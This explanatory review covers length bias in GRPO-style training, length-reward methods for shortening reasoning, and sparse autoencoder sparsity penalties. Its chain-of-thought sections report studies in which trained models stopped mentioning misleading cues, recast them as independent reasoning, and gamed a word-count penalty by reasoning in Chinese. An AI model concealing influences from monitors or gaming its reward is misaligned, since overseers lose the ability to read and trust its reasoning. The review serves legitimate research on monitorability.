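Every token in a response has the same advantage, which the factor 1/|y_i| divides by the response's length. With an advantage of −1, each token in a wrong answer gets a weight of −0.01 if the answer has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000. With an advantage of +1, each token in a correct answer gets 0.01 or 0.001. Training therefore discourages each token less in longer wrong answers and reinforces each token more in shorter correct ones.

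Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) diagnosed this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* by deriving the gradient of the average reward, which contains no division by length. Dividing by length makes the model learn as if each response's advantage were A/|y| instead of A. Being right instead of wrong then matters a tenth as much among 1,000-token answers as among 100-token answers.

GRPO's division by answer length can make answers longer or shorter on average, depending on how many are correct. Suppose half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones are 100 tokens long, the rest are 1,000, and the policy has a separate adjustable score for each of the four kinds. If 20 percent of the answers are correct, a small step along GRPO's gradient raises the share of long answers. At 50 percent accuracy the share stays the same, and at 80 percent it falls. Without the division, it stays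 the same in all three cases. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that low accuracy leads to longer answers and high accuracy to shorter ones.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly argues that when PPO averages the loss over the response, mostly negative rewards favor longer responses and mostly positive rewards favor shorter ones. As support, it reports a training run in which the loss fell as responses grew. This correlation is weak evidence that the loss caused the growth, because dividing a positive loss by a larger number shrinks it whatever made the responses longer.

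Unlike GRPO's, PPO's written objective does not divide each response's loss by its length. But Liu, Chen and colleagues found this division in all five open-source PPO programs they examined, some of which predate GRPO. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where developers pack text into blocks of fixed length. Dividing by a constant length is harmless, but in reinforcement learning the length varies from one response to the next.

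### Removing the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which divides each response's loss by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by the response's length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, because that division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong.

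When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on mathematics problems with GRPO and Dr. GRPO, answers grew longer as the reward rose under both methods, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks substantially shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining showed a similar difference. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by answer length and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the length division.

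Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, also tested the correction. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on only its correct responses or only its wrong ones, using both standard GRPO and the unbiased version. Removing the bias had little effect on accuracy, lowering it by 0.4 to 1.8 points on two mathematics competitions.

Their results also give indirect evidence about length. When they cut off answers at 8,192 tokens, the model trained on wrong responses with standard GRPO lost 5.3 and 4.8 points on the two competitions, while the one trained on correct responses lost 3.8 and 2.4. One would expect this if learning from wrong responses produces longer answers. With the unbiased version, the drops were 4.9 and 4.2 points against 3.7 and 2.6. About three quarters of the difference between the two kinds of training remained, so most of it apparently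 didn't come from the division.

### Why wrong answers are longer

Several studies have measured whether training lengthens wrong answers more than correct ones. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, correct answers grew slightly longer, while wrong answers first shrank and then grew substantially. A simpler method that raised the probability of correct responses and lowered that of wrong ones had the same effect. When the researchers trained only on correct responses, neither kind of answer grew much.

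They attribute the growth to spreading the advantage evenly over tokens and scaling it by length. Their comparison suggests that learning from wrong answers matters, but it doesn't show that the division is responsible. A selection effect can also raise the average length of wrong answers, even if the model writes no more on any given puzzle. As training progresses, the model solves the easier puzzles, so the remaining wrong answers come increasingly from hard ones, which may require more text.

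*R2PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller change when it compared an early GRPO model with a later one on 100 grade-school math problems. Correct answers stayed at about 212 tokens, while wrong answers grew from 281 to 295, a 5 percent increase that the paper calls a "length explosion". If there was one answer per problem, the model's accuracy of about 80 percent means this increase was measured on only about 20 wrong answers. Most of the length gap between correct and wrong answers already existed after 100 training steps.

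*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) provides a clearer test of when dividing the loss by answer length matters. With GRPO's averaging, Qwen3-1.7B-Base developed wrong answers that were much longer than its correct ones, and training was unstable. A model that had already learned to imitate long reasoning trained stably. At the start of training, the standard deviation of answer length for the same prompt was 110 percent of the mean for the first model and 45 percent for the second. This fits the formula, because dividing by length would not favor any answer if all answers to a prompt were equally long.

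### Other ways of averaging

DAPO, an open training system, adds up the loss terms for all tokens in a group and divides by the number of tokens, so each token of a long wrong answer gets the same penalty as a token of a short one. But if eight correct answers average 500 tokens and eight wrong ones average 1,000, the wrong answers make up two thirds of the group's tokens. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call this "sign-length coupling" in *Balanced Aggregation* and regard it as a separate bias.

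That label is debatable, because the gradient of the average reward also sums over a response's tokens without dividing by its length, so longer responses naturally contribute more terms. The problem may instead be instability. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) confirms the bias in GRPO and notes that Dr. GRPO reduces it but makes gradients noisier. DAPO's denominator introduces a different distortion by giving less weight per token to prompts with long answers.

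Huang and colleagues propose averaging over tokens separately within the correct and the wrong answers, then weighting the two averages by the number of answers in each set. They compared this with the other two rules on two models and two sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy on six benchmarks at the end of training:

| Model and training problems | Per response (GRPO) | Per token (DAPO) | Balanced |
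|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

They argue that averaging per token is better when lengths vary a lot, as with the 7-billion-parameter model, and that averaging per response is better when wrong answers are much longer than correct ones, as with the smaller model. The final accuracies only partly fit this explanation, because averaging per response gave higher accuracy in one of the two comparisons with the larger model. Balanced averaging did best in three of the four cases, though usually by less than a point.

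Even practical guides disagree about which averaging rule makes answers grow longer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) attributes this growth to averaging per token and recommends averaging within each response first. But the problem it describes, in which a long wrong answer's penalty is spread thinly over many tokens, occurs under the rule it recommends. Its advice therefore seems backwards, at least for this bias.

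Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) replaces GRPO's separate probability ratios with one ratio for the whole response:

s_i = (π(y_i|x)/π_old(y_i|x))^(1/|y_i|),

where π_old is the policy that wrote the response. The exponent puts a factor of 1/|y_i| into the gradient, so the length bias remains. Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that it matters more here than in GRPO. GSPO clips whole responses instead of single tokens, and with commonly used settings it clips more wrong responses than correct ones. The correct responses that remain then dominate the update, and among these the division favors short ones.

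In one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model that also reads images, answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, with all other settings the same. Multiplying each response's term in the loss by the response's length, a correction called LUSPO, stopped the collapse in length. Text-only models also wrote more and scored higher under LUSPO than under GSPO. Qwen2.5-7B's answers averaged 3,940 tokens instead of 2,611, and its average accuracy was 41.3 percent instead of 37.3. For a 30-billion-parameter model, length increased from 6,757 to 11,014 tokens, and accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 76.7 to 83.6 percent.

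The same paper calls the bias "not very significant" in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and wrong answers generally balance. It doesn't compare GRPO with a corrected version to test this. The balance also applies only to average length. In the example with 50 percent accuracy, the overall share of long answers stayed constant, but it rose among wrong answers and fell among correct ones.

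GRPO can also shorten answers drastically. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO reduced the average response almost to nothing, apparently because the model could earn the reward without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers removed the length penalty from the paper's own reward, responses grew out of control. These results show that the reward can affect response length more than the loss's division by length does.

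### Do longer answers mean better reasoning?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose answers grew steadily longer during reinforcement learning, made this question prominent. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that its base model already wrote self-correction phrases such as "wait" before any reinforcement learning. The trained model wrote them more often, but answers containing them weren't necessarily more accurate. These findings give reason to doubt what many people had concluded from the longer answers, that the model was learning to check and correct itself.

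Some growth in answer length seems useful. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that first trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer. When the developers raised the limit to 16,000, the average answer grew from about 4,000 to 6,500 tokens within 500 steps, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 55 to 62 percent. Both then leveled off. The timing suggests the original limit was too low, though it doesn't show that every added token helped.

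The training problems also affect length. Liu, Yin and colleagues used GSPO to train an image-reading model, and its answers got steadily shorter when it trained on one set of science questions. When they added mathematics problems that needed longer reasoning, its answers got longer. The loss was the same in both runs, so the difference must have come from the problems and the rewards the model could earn on them.

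Longer answers can also spread to problems that don't need them. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) tracked questions that a model answered correctly in every sample before training. GRPO lengthened the answers to these questions on both training and test problems. If every answer in a group is correct, every advantage is zero, so neither the reward nor the division by length can directly lengthen that group's answers. The growth probably carried over from harder problems, where words like "wait" and "however" became more frequent at the same time. Supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use GRPO's formula, also lengthened the answers.

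Nohara and colleagues trained several versions of each of three models, varying mainly how strongly training discouraged long answers. In many cases, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then leveled off or fell. On the 2024 AIME, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7 percent with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without length control scored 19.5 percent with more than 12,000. On one model, the pattern persisted when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length, so cutting answers off wasn't the only cause.

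The extra length still made the most common answer correct more often when the researchers sampled many answers to each problem, even where the accuracy of a single answer had stopped rising. Individual answers had also become more varied. On the 2025 AIME, the hardest test, two of the three models kept improving up to the longest answers in the experiment.

It is less clear how to avoid the unnecessary part of the growth. *Sample More to Think Less* (2025) reports that sampling more answers and training only on the most concise ones matched GRPO's accuracy with much less added length. Nohara and colleagues tried a simple version of this method on two models, and the answers became longer instead. They suspect that discarding the longest samples removed the long wrong answers, so the models no longer learned to avoid them.

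## What is lost when a model is rewarded for reasoning briefly?

Developers can also shorten a model's reasoning by making the reward depend on length. They want to remove only waste, but no program can reliably identify it, so they count tokens instead. A token count doesn't distinguish a repeated calculation from a useful check or an admission that the user's opinion swayed the answer. Many researchers therefore worry that length rewards will remove the text that people read to oversee a model. The most thorough experiments so far, on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, found that the main loss was in consistency. The trained models often answered less consistently, which made their reasoning a poorer guide to what they would do. Outside influences on an answer mostly stayed visible in the reasoning unless training had shortened it drastically.

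### A cutoff, a target and a comparison

The simplest length reward is a hard cutoff. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, give a response the reward

r = 1 if its first L tokens contain a correct final answer, and 0 otherwise.

With a limit of 4,000 tokens, correct answers of 500 and 3,900 tokens earn the same reward, while one that needs 4,100 earns nothing. If all the sampled answers to a problem are correct and fit within the limit, their rewards are equal and training no longer favors shorter ones. If every answer exceeds the limit, the rewards are also equal, at zero, so a limit that is too tight gives the model nothing to learn from on the hardest problems. Hou and colleagues get some of their best results by lowering the limit in stages, from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000.

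Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead add a target length to each prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens." (The method has nothing to do with the L1 penalty on features.) The reward is

r = c − α·|n* − n|,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n* is the target, n is the actual length and α is 0.0003. Missing the target by 3,333 tokens therefore costs as much as getting the answer wrong. If the target is 100 tokens, a correct answer of 3,600 tokens earns −0.05, less than the 0 for a wrong answer of exactly 100. The penalty also applies to answers that are too short. With a target of 3,000, a correct answer of 500 tokens earns only 0.25, so the model gains by writing 2,500 more tokens whether or not they help.

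A variant, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum. Its reward is c·clip(α·(n* − n) + 0.5, 0, 1), where clip keeps the value between 0 and 1. A wrong answer can no longer outscore a correct one, and if α is still 0.0003, being shorter stops raising the reward once an answer is 1,667 tokens under the maximum. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a Korean reasoning model with both versions.

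The group length penalty, from Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, compares each answer with the others sampled for the same problem. Its length score is

λ = 0.5 − (n − n_min)/(n_max − n_min),

where n_min and n_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A correct answer's reward changes by β·λ. A wrong answer's does so only if λ is negative, so a wrong answer never profits from being short. Three correct answers of 500, 1,000 and 2,500 tokens get scores of 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5. Answers of 50, 100 and 250 tokens would get the same scores, and so would the shortest and longest of three answers with 500, 501 and 502 tokens. The shortest correct answer always gains, so the pressure doesn't end once answers are short enough. It disappears only if all the answers have the same length, in which case the score is zero.

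Lowering β may not help much with the answers of 500, 1,000 and 2,500 tokens either. GRPO rescales advantages by the spread of rewards, so a group of just these three correct answers gets advantages of 0.98, 0.39 and −1.37 for any β above zero. β matters only when the group contains both correct and wrong answers. Kimi Team and colleagues had seen longer reasoning improve performance and found that the length penalty could slow early training, so they trained without it at first.

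### How much reasoning is waste?

Much of the reasoning that is lost seems to be unnecessary. ThinkPrune shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer on four mathematics benchmarks from 10,355 to 3,574 tokens, while its accuracy went from 56.8 to 57.4 percent. Per 1,000 tokens, phrases that signal hesitation became much rarer, self-checks slightly rarer, and words for the calculation itself slightly more common. But this model had previously been trained only to imitate a larger model's reasoning, so its first round of reinforcement learning may have raised its accuracy enough to hide a loss from shortening.

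The average accuracy of QwQ-32B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, fell from 85.6 to 82.4 percent as its answers shrank from 8,763 to 4,494 tokens. It lost 1.3 points on MATH-500, the easiest of the four benchmarks as judged by length, and 6.3 points on the 2024 AIME. One would expect this pattern from a cutoff that gives no credit for long solutions. Accuracy on the AIME also dropped sharply once the average length fell below a certain point.

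Very short reasoning may also make answers less consistent. In three of the four cases that Nohara and colleagues highlight, a model's samples matched its most common answer most often when the reasoning was of intermediate length. With shorter reasoning, the models often hadn't settled on an answer.

One of the methods tested, ALP, is meant to remove waste more selectively. It multiplies the penalty on each token by the share of attempts that solve the problem. With 16 attempts, the penalty per token is 16 times as large on a problem the model always solves as on one it solves once. But the best penalty strength varied from model to model, so developers would have to find it by trial and error.

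### The text that overseers read

A reasoning model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer, and overseers can search it for signs of misbehavior. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why this can work. On hard enough tasks, a model has to write out intermediate results because it can't do all the work internally. On easier tasks, it may write them out of habit. They warn that a length penalty might lead a model to skip important steps. Steps that the model writes only out of habit seem more likely to be skipped.

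Suppose a model writes a 30-token sentence admitting that the user's opinion influenced its correct answer. Removing the sentence doesn't make the answer wrong. Under ThinkPrune, removing it doesn't raise the reward if the answer already fits within the limit. Under L1, removing it raises the reward by 0.009 if the answer is over the target length and lowers it by 0.009 if the answer is under. Under a group length penalty, removing it from an answer in the middle of the group raises the reward by 0.015β when lengths span 2,000 tokens and by 0.3β when they span 100. The formulas therefore suggest that the group penalty puts such sentences at the greatest risk, and that the risk grows as answers become more similar in length.

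In October 2026, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues tested all three methods in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on about 2,200 competition mathematics problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty. The ThinkPrune limit was 3,000 tokens for Qwen3-8B and 4,000 for the other two models. The nine trained models gave 15 settings, because they tested each L1 model with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.

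They took their measure of faithfulness from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A predictor, which is another language model, sees a question and the tested model's answer. It then has to guess how the model will answer a similar question, first without the model's reasoning on the original question and then with it. If a₀ and a₁ are the shares of correct guesses without and with the reasoning, the score is

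(a₁ − a₀)/(1 − a₀).

For Qwen3-8B before training, a₀ was 68.30 percent and a₁ was 77.76 percent, so the reasoning achieved 29.8 percent of the possible improvement. Mayne and colleagues found scores of 11 to 37 percent for explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The score measures whether the text helps someone predict the model's behavior, not whether it describes the model's internal computation.

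Monitorability here means whether a monitor that reads only the reasoning can tell that something in the prompt changed the answer, as measured in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a model picks an answer 20 percent of the time without a cue, and 50 percent of the time when the prompt contains a cue favoring that answer. Then the cue accounts for at least (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5 = 60 percent of the times it picks that answer with the cue present. A monitor that flags 45 percent of these cases scores 0.45/0.6 = 0.75, and one that flags 60 percent or more scores the maximum of 1. The final score multiplies this by a factor that falls as false alarms increase, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

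### Less consistent answers

For faithfulness, Lewis-Lim and colleagues used seven datasets. Six ask for a prediction about a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes, and the seventh asks which group a self-driving car should spare. Three predictor models produced these average scores:

| Model | Before | ThinkPrune | Group penalty | L1, 512 | L1, 1,000 | L1, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
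| Qwen3-8B | 29.8% | 29.6% | 33.1% | 30.6% | 26.4% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.7% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.3% | 26.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | 38.4% | 38.5% | 29.7% | 21.5% | 21.3% | 20.3% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings: eight of the nine with L1, two of the three with the group penalty and one of the three with ThinkPrune. It rose in one setting. The group penalty made Qwen3-8B's reasoning 65 percent shorter, to about 350 tokens, and more useful to the predictors. Olmo3-7B with an L1 target of 3,000 wrote nearly three times as much and had the largest loss in the table.

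Across the 15 settings, changes in faithfulness correlated much more strongly with changes in answer consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). The researchers measured consistency by asking each question ten times. If a model gives its most common answer only 60 percent of the time, even a perfect explanation can't help anyone predict its answer more often than that. Lower consistency therefore lowers the highest possible faithfulness score, which accounts for part of the 0.87 correlation.

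Olmo3-7B's diabetes predictions show how this can happen. Before training, it predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no diabetes for 99 percent of the others. With an L1 target of 1,000, it predicted diabetes in 91 percent of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half of those for prediabetic patients and a quarter of those for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, and its faithfulness score on this dataset fell from 76.7 to 11.8 percent. On a bank marketing dataset, by contrast, L1 made Qwen3-4B more consistent, and its faithfulness score rose by around 20 points.

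Inconsistency doesn't explain all of the loss. The lower ceiling accounts for more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings that had one. In the other three, all with Qwen3-4B, it accounts for only 24 to 49 percent, so the reasoning had also become less informative. The reasoning helped least on pairs of questions that the model answered differently, where an overseer would need it most. Even before training, the reasoning made the predictors' guesses on these pairs 2 to 3 points worse, and in ten settings training made them worse by another 3 to 8 points.

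### Influences that stay visible

The monitorability results were better. In one test, the models advised users whose preferences were evident from their messages or files, and a monitor had to detect when an answer had shifted to please the user. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its starting point, even when its reasoning was up to 70 percent shorter. The shortest reasoning still tended to begin by summarizing the user's views and relating the answer to them.

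The other test used 150 medical exam questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most colleagues favor a wrong answer. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. With an L1 target of 512 tokens, however, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The loss depended on how much shorter the reasoning was than the original model's (a correlation of 0.68), not on its absolute length.

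The reasoning hid the cue's influence in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue. The monitor classified the reasoning as ignoring the cue in 40 percent of responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6 percent before training. Qwen3-4B more often kept the cue but presented it as confirmation of a clinical argument. The share of such responses that did this rose from 11 to 37 percent. Some models also became easier to mislead. The group penalty raised the effect of one kind of medical cue on Olmo3-7B's answers by 15 percentage points.

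Earlier evidence on length pressure and monitoring was mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that Guan and colleagues had also worried that shorter reasoning might omit something important. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed it in toy tasks by penalizing reasoning above a fixed length. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect from penalizing the number of words, but their models learned to exploit the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, which has no spaces between words, so a simple word count would register very few.

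The new results don't refute Kaufmann and colleagues, because Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained only on mathematics. Those problems contain no user opinions or misleading colleagues, so the length reward never directly penalized mentioning them. Any effect on such mentions had to carry over from mathematics. Rewarding brevity while training on ordinary conversations could do more damage.

### Which effects come from the formula?

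Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured the average number of reasoning tokens and the accuracy (in parentheses) on MATH-500, which help separate the effect of each formula from the effect of shortness:

| Model | Before | ThinkPrune | Group penalty | L1, 1,000 | L1, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4,406 (92%) | 1,781 (91%) | 855 (91%) | 429 (70%) | 2,687 (87%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 5,497 (89%) | 1,061 (93%) | 893 (90%) | 752 (75%) | 2,474 (87%) |
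| Olmo3-7B | 5,050 (92%) | 3,410 (93%) | 1,467 (90%) | 1,292 (71%) | 1,422 (67%) |

The group penalty shortened reasoning more than ThinkPrune did on every model, as expected from a reward that always favors the shortest answer. ThinkPrune's formula explains its results less well, since it gave Qwen3-4B no reason to go below the 4,000-token limit, yet the model ended up at about 1,000. The training problems were probably harder than those in MATH-500, and a model may need to average well below the limit for its longest attempts to fit.

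Shortness alone can't explain L1's accuracy losses. Olmo3-7B wrote about 1,400 tokens both with the group penalty and with an L1 target of 3,000, but it got 90 percent of the problems right with the group penalty and 67 percent with L1. The reason may be that L1's formula can score a wrong answer of the right length above a correct one. But this flaw needn't do much harm, since Aggarwal and Welleck's own model was only about 1 percent less accurate than the same model trained without length targets.

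Training seems to have failed for Olmo3-7B. The model wrote 1,231 tokens when asked for 512 and 1,422 when asked for 3,000, so it had hardly learned to follow the targets. Its three L1 settings also had the largest drops in faithfulness in the study, which look more like the result of failed optimization than of surrogate bias. Faithfulness fell in 8 of the remaining 12 settings.

The study also lacks a model trained on the same problems without length pressure, so reinforcement learning on mathematics could have made some answers less consistent. ThinkPrune comes closest to this comparison because it doesn't penalize answers within the length limit. It didn't reduce faithfulness on two of the three models, which suggests that reinforcement learning wasn't the main cause. But the group penalty, which applies the most persistent length pressure, raised faithfulness on Qwen3-8B, so the form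 of the reward doesn't reliably predict whether faithfulness falls.

The same uncertainty affects a finding about refusals. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that training Qwen3-8B with L1 lowered its share of safe responses to harmful requests from 68.8 to 58.8 percent. In two smaller models, the share fell by less than 2 points. The researchers suggest that L1 overwrote some of the larger model's safety training, or that the model no longer had room to consider whether a request was harmful, but they tested neither explanation. Adding "Be concise" to the original model's instructions, without further training, lowered the share to 63.0 percent, even though its responses to these requests became longer on average.

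These findings may not carry over to the most capable models. Lewis-Lim and colleagues couldn't test long tasks with hidden objectives because even 32-billion-parameter models failed to complete them reliably. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and predicts that monitoring will become harder as models become more intelligent. Safety researchers were already saying in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra reasoned less in visible text (Constantin, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026), though a length reward is only one possible cause. A model that can do more of its reasoning internally can drop more of the written part without losing accuracy, so a length reward that now removes mostly repetition could start to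 remove steps that overseers need to see.

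## What does a sparsity penalty reward in tools that explain a model?

Overseers who can't rely on a model's written reasoning can try to read its internal activity instead. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activity as a sum of a few learned features. Developers want these features to match the concepts the model uses, but they can't measure that directly. They train for sparsity instead, meaning few active features per input. Sparsity is also hard to optimize, so many developers have used its convex stand-in, the L1 penalty. L1 makes the tool understate how strongly features are active, but newer designs have largely fixed this. Sparse features can still differ from the model's concepts, and a feature may stay inactive when the concept in its label is present. These errors in the tool don't change how the monitored model behaves.

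### A sum of few features

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. A single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and these directions overlap slightly, so the model can represent more concepts than the list has numbers. For example, the activation for the token "Canada" might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America" and "starts with C" (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026, *Sparse but Wrong*).

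A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its encoder computes a strength f_i, zero or higher, for each feature i. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction d_i by that strength and adds up the results to reconstruct the activation x. The classic training loss is

‖x − Σ f_i·d_i‖² + λ·Σ f_i,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty. An L0 penalty would count the features with f_i above zero instead. Autoencoders have far more features than the activation has numbers, so without a limit on active features, countless combinations would reconstruct it equally well. A short list of features is also easier for people to read.

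Even a sparse and accurate reconstruction may explain nothing. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature, by giving each activation its own feature. This gap between a low L0 and features that match the model's concepts is separate from the gap between L1 and L0.

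### Why L1 understates strength

Consider one feature with a direction of length 1. Let x be its true strength and a the strength that the autoencoder reports. With a factor of ½ to simplify the arithmetic, the loss is

½(x − a)² + λ|a|.

For positive a, the slope is a − x + λ, which is zero at a = x − λ. If x is between 0 and λ, the slope is positive for every positive a, so the minimum is at a = 0. An L0 penalty would instead charge a fixed amount μ for any a other than zero. The best choice is then either a = x, which costs μ, or a = 0, which costs ½x². With λ = 0.25 and μ = 0.03125, both penalties drop features weaker than 0.25, but they treat stronger ones differently:

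| True strength | Reported with L1 | Reported with L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.0 |

This understatement is called shrinkage. It also distorts comparisons, since a feature twice as strong as another (1.0 against 0.5) appears three times as strong.

L1 also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction leaves the reconstruction and L0 unchanged but halves the penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to prevent this: fixing the length of each direction at 1, or multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

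Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured shrinkage in a toy model that compresses 32 known concepts into 8 numbers. The model represents 22 of them well and drops the rest. Bal trained one autoencoder with L1 and another with TopK, a design that keeps only the k largest strengths and has no penalty. Both used about four active features per input. Bal then kept each autoencoder's choice of active features and their directions, and adjusted only the strengths to minimize the reconstruction error on new inputs:

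| Autoencoder | Fall in reconstruction error | Average change in strength |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 64.8% | −0.05% |

The clearest evidence of shrinkage is that re-fitting raised the L1 strengths by nearly a quarter but hardly changed the TopK strengths on average. The 91 percent fall in L1's error is harder to interpret, because TopK's error also fell, by 65 percent, even though its strengths had no consistent bias. Re-fitting must therefore correct other mistakes as well.

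An earlier experiment on a one-layer language model suggests that shrinkage isn't the main harm. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, took a trained L1 autoencoder, froze its directions, and learned a new scale and offset for each feature. This eliminated the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap between that autoencoder and their gated design, so L1 had probably led to worse directions too. Bal's result is compatible with this one because Bal fitted the strengths separately for every input, which can correct far more than one scale and offset per feature.

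### Replacing the L1 penalty

In the Gated design from that paper, one part of the encoder determines which features are active and another measures their strengths. The L1 penalty applies only to the first part. Shrinkage disappeared in the two models where the researchers measured it, and Gated autoencoders typically needed about half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction.

JumpReLU, the design in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each feature its own threshold. Strengths above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero. The training loss penalizes L0 itself instead of a surrogate, but the gradient has to be approximated. Like a count of mistakes, L0 has no useful derivative for any single input. Its average over many inputs does change smoothly as the threshold moves, because the feature switches on or off for only a few inputs at a time. The training program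 estimates this change from inputs where the feature's strength is within a narrow window around the threshold. If 50 of 10,000 inputs fall within a window 0.01 wide, raising the threshold by 0.001 should switch the feature off for about five of them. Narrowing the window makes the estimate less biased but noisier.

TopK sets L0 directly through k, so it needs no penalty and its loss is just the reconstruction error. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active features than others.

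| Design | What it fixes | What it adds or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | L1 no longer lowers the reported strengths | L1 still affects which features are active; each training step needs 50% more computation |
| JumpReLU | No L1 penalty; each feature has its own threshold | Approximate gradients; L0 can miss its target; a few features are active very often |
| TopK | No L1 penalty; L0 is exact | Simple and complex inputs get the same number of features; many features can stop activating |

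In Gao and colleagues' experiments, up to 90 percent of features went dead without countermeasures. With countermeasures, only 7 percent were dead in the largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4's activations. JumpReLU's overly frequent features are a smaller problem. Those active on more than 10 percent of tokens tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06 percent of the features in an autoencoder with 131,000. JumpReLU's L0 can also drift from its target. When *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added noise during training, L0 fell as low as 122 against a target of 256.

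In *Jumping Ahead*, randomly chosen features from all three designs were similarly interpretable in both human ratings and automated tests. Researchers still choose TopK to avoid shrinkage, as in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning models. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which studies vision models, adds sparsity terms to TopK, so fixing the number of active features may not be enough.

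### Concepts that only look new

L1 can also mislead researchers about what training has changed. A crosscoder is an autoencoder that describes two models at once, such as a base model and its chat version. Each feature has one strength per input and a separate direction for each model. If the base model's direction has zero length, the feature appears to be "chat-only", which suggests that chat training created the concept.

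*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this can go wrong. The L1 penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the combined length of its two directions. Suppose the strength is 1 and a concept would need a direction of length 1.0 in the chat model but only 0.2 in the base model. With λ = 0.25, the earlier formula reduces these lengths to 0.75 and 0, so the concept looks new even though the base model already had it.

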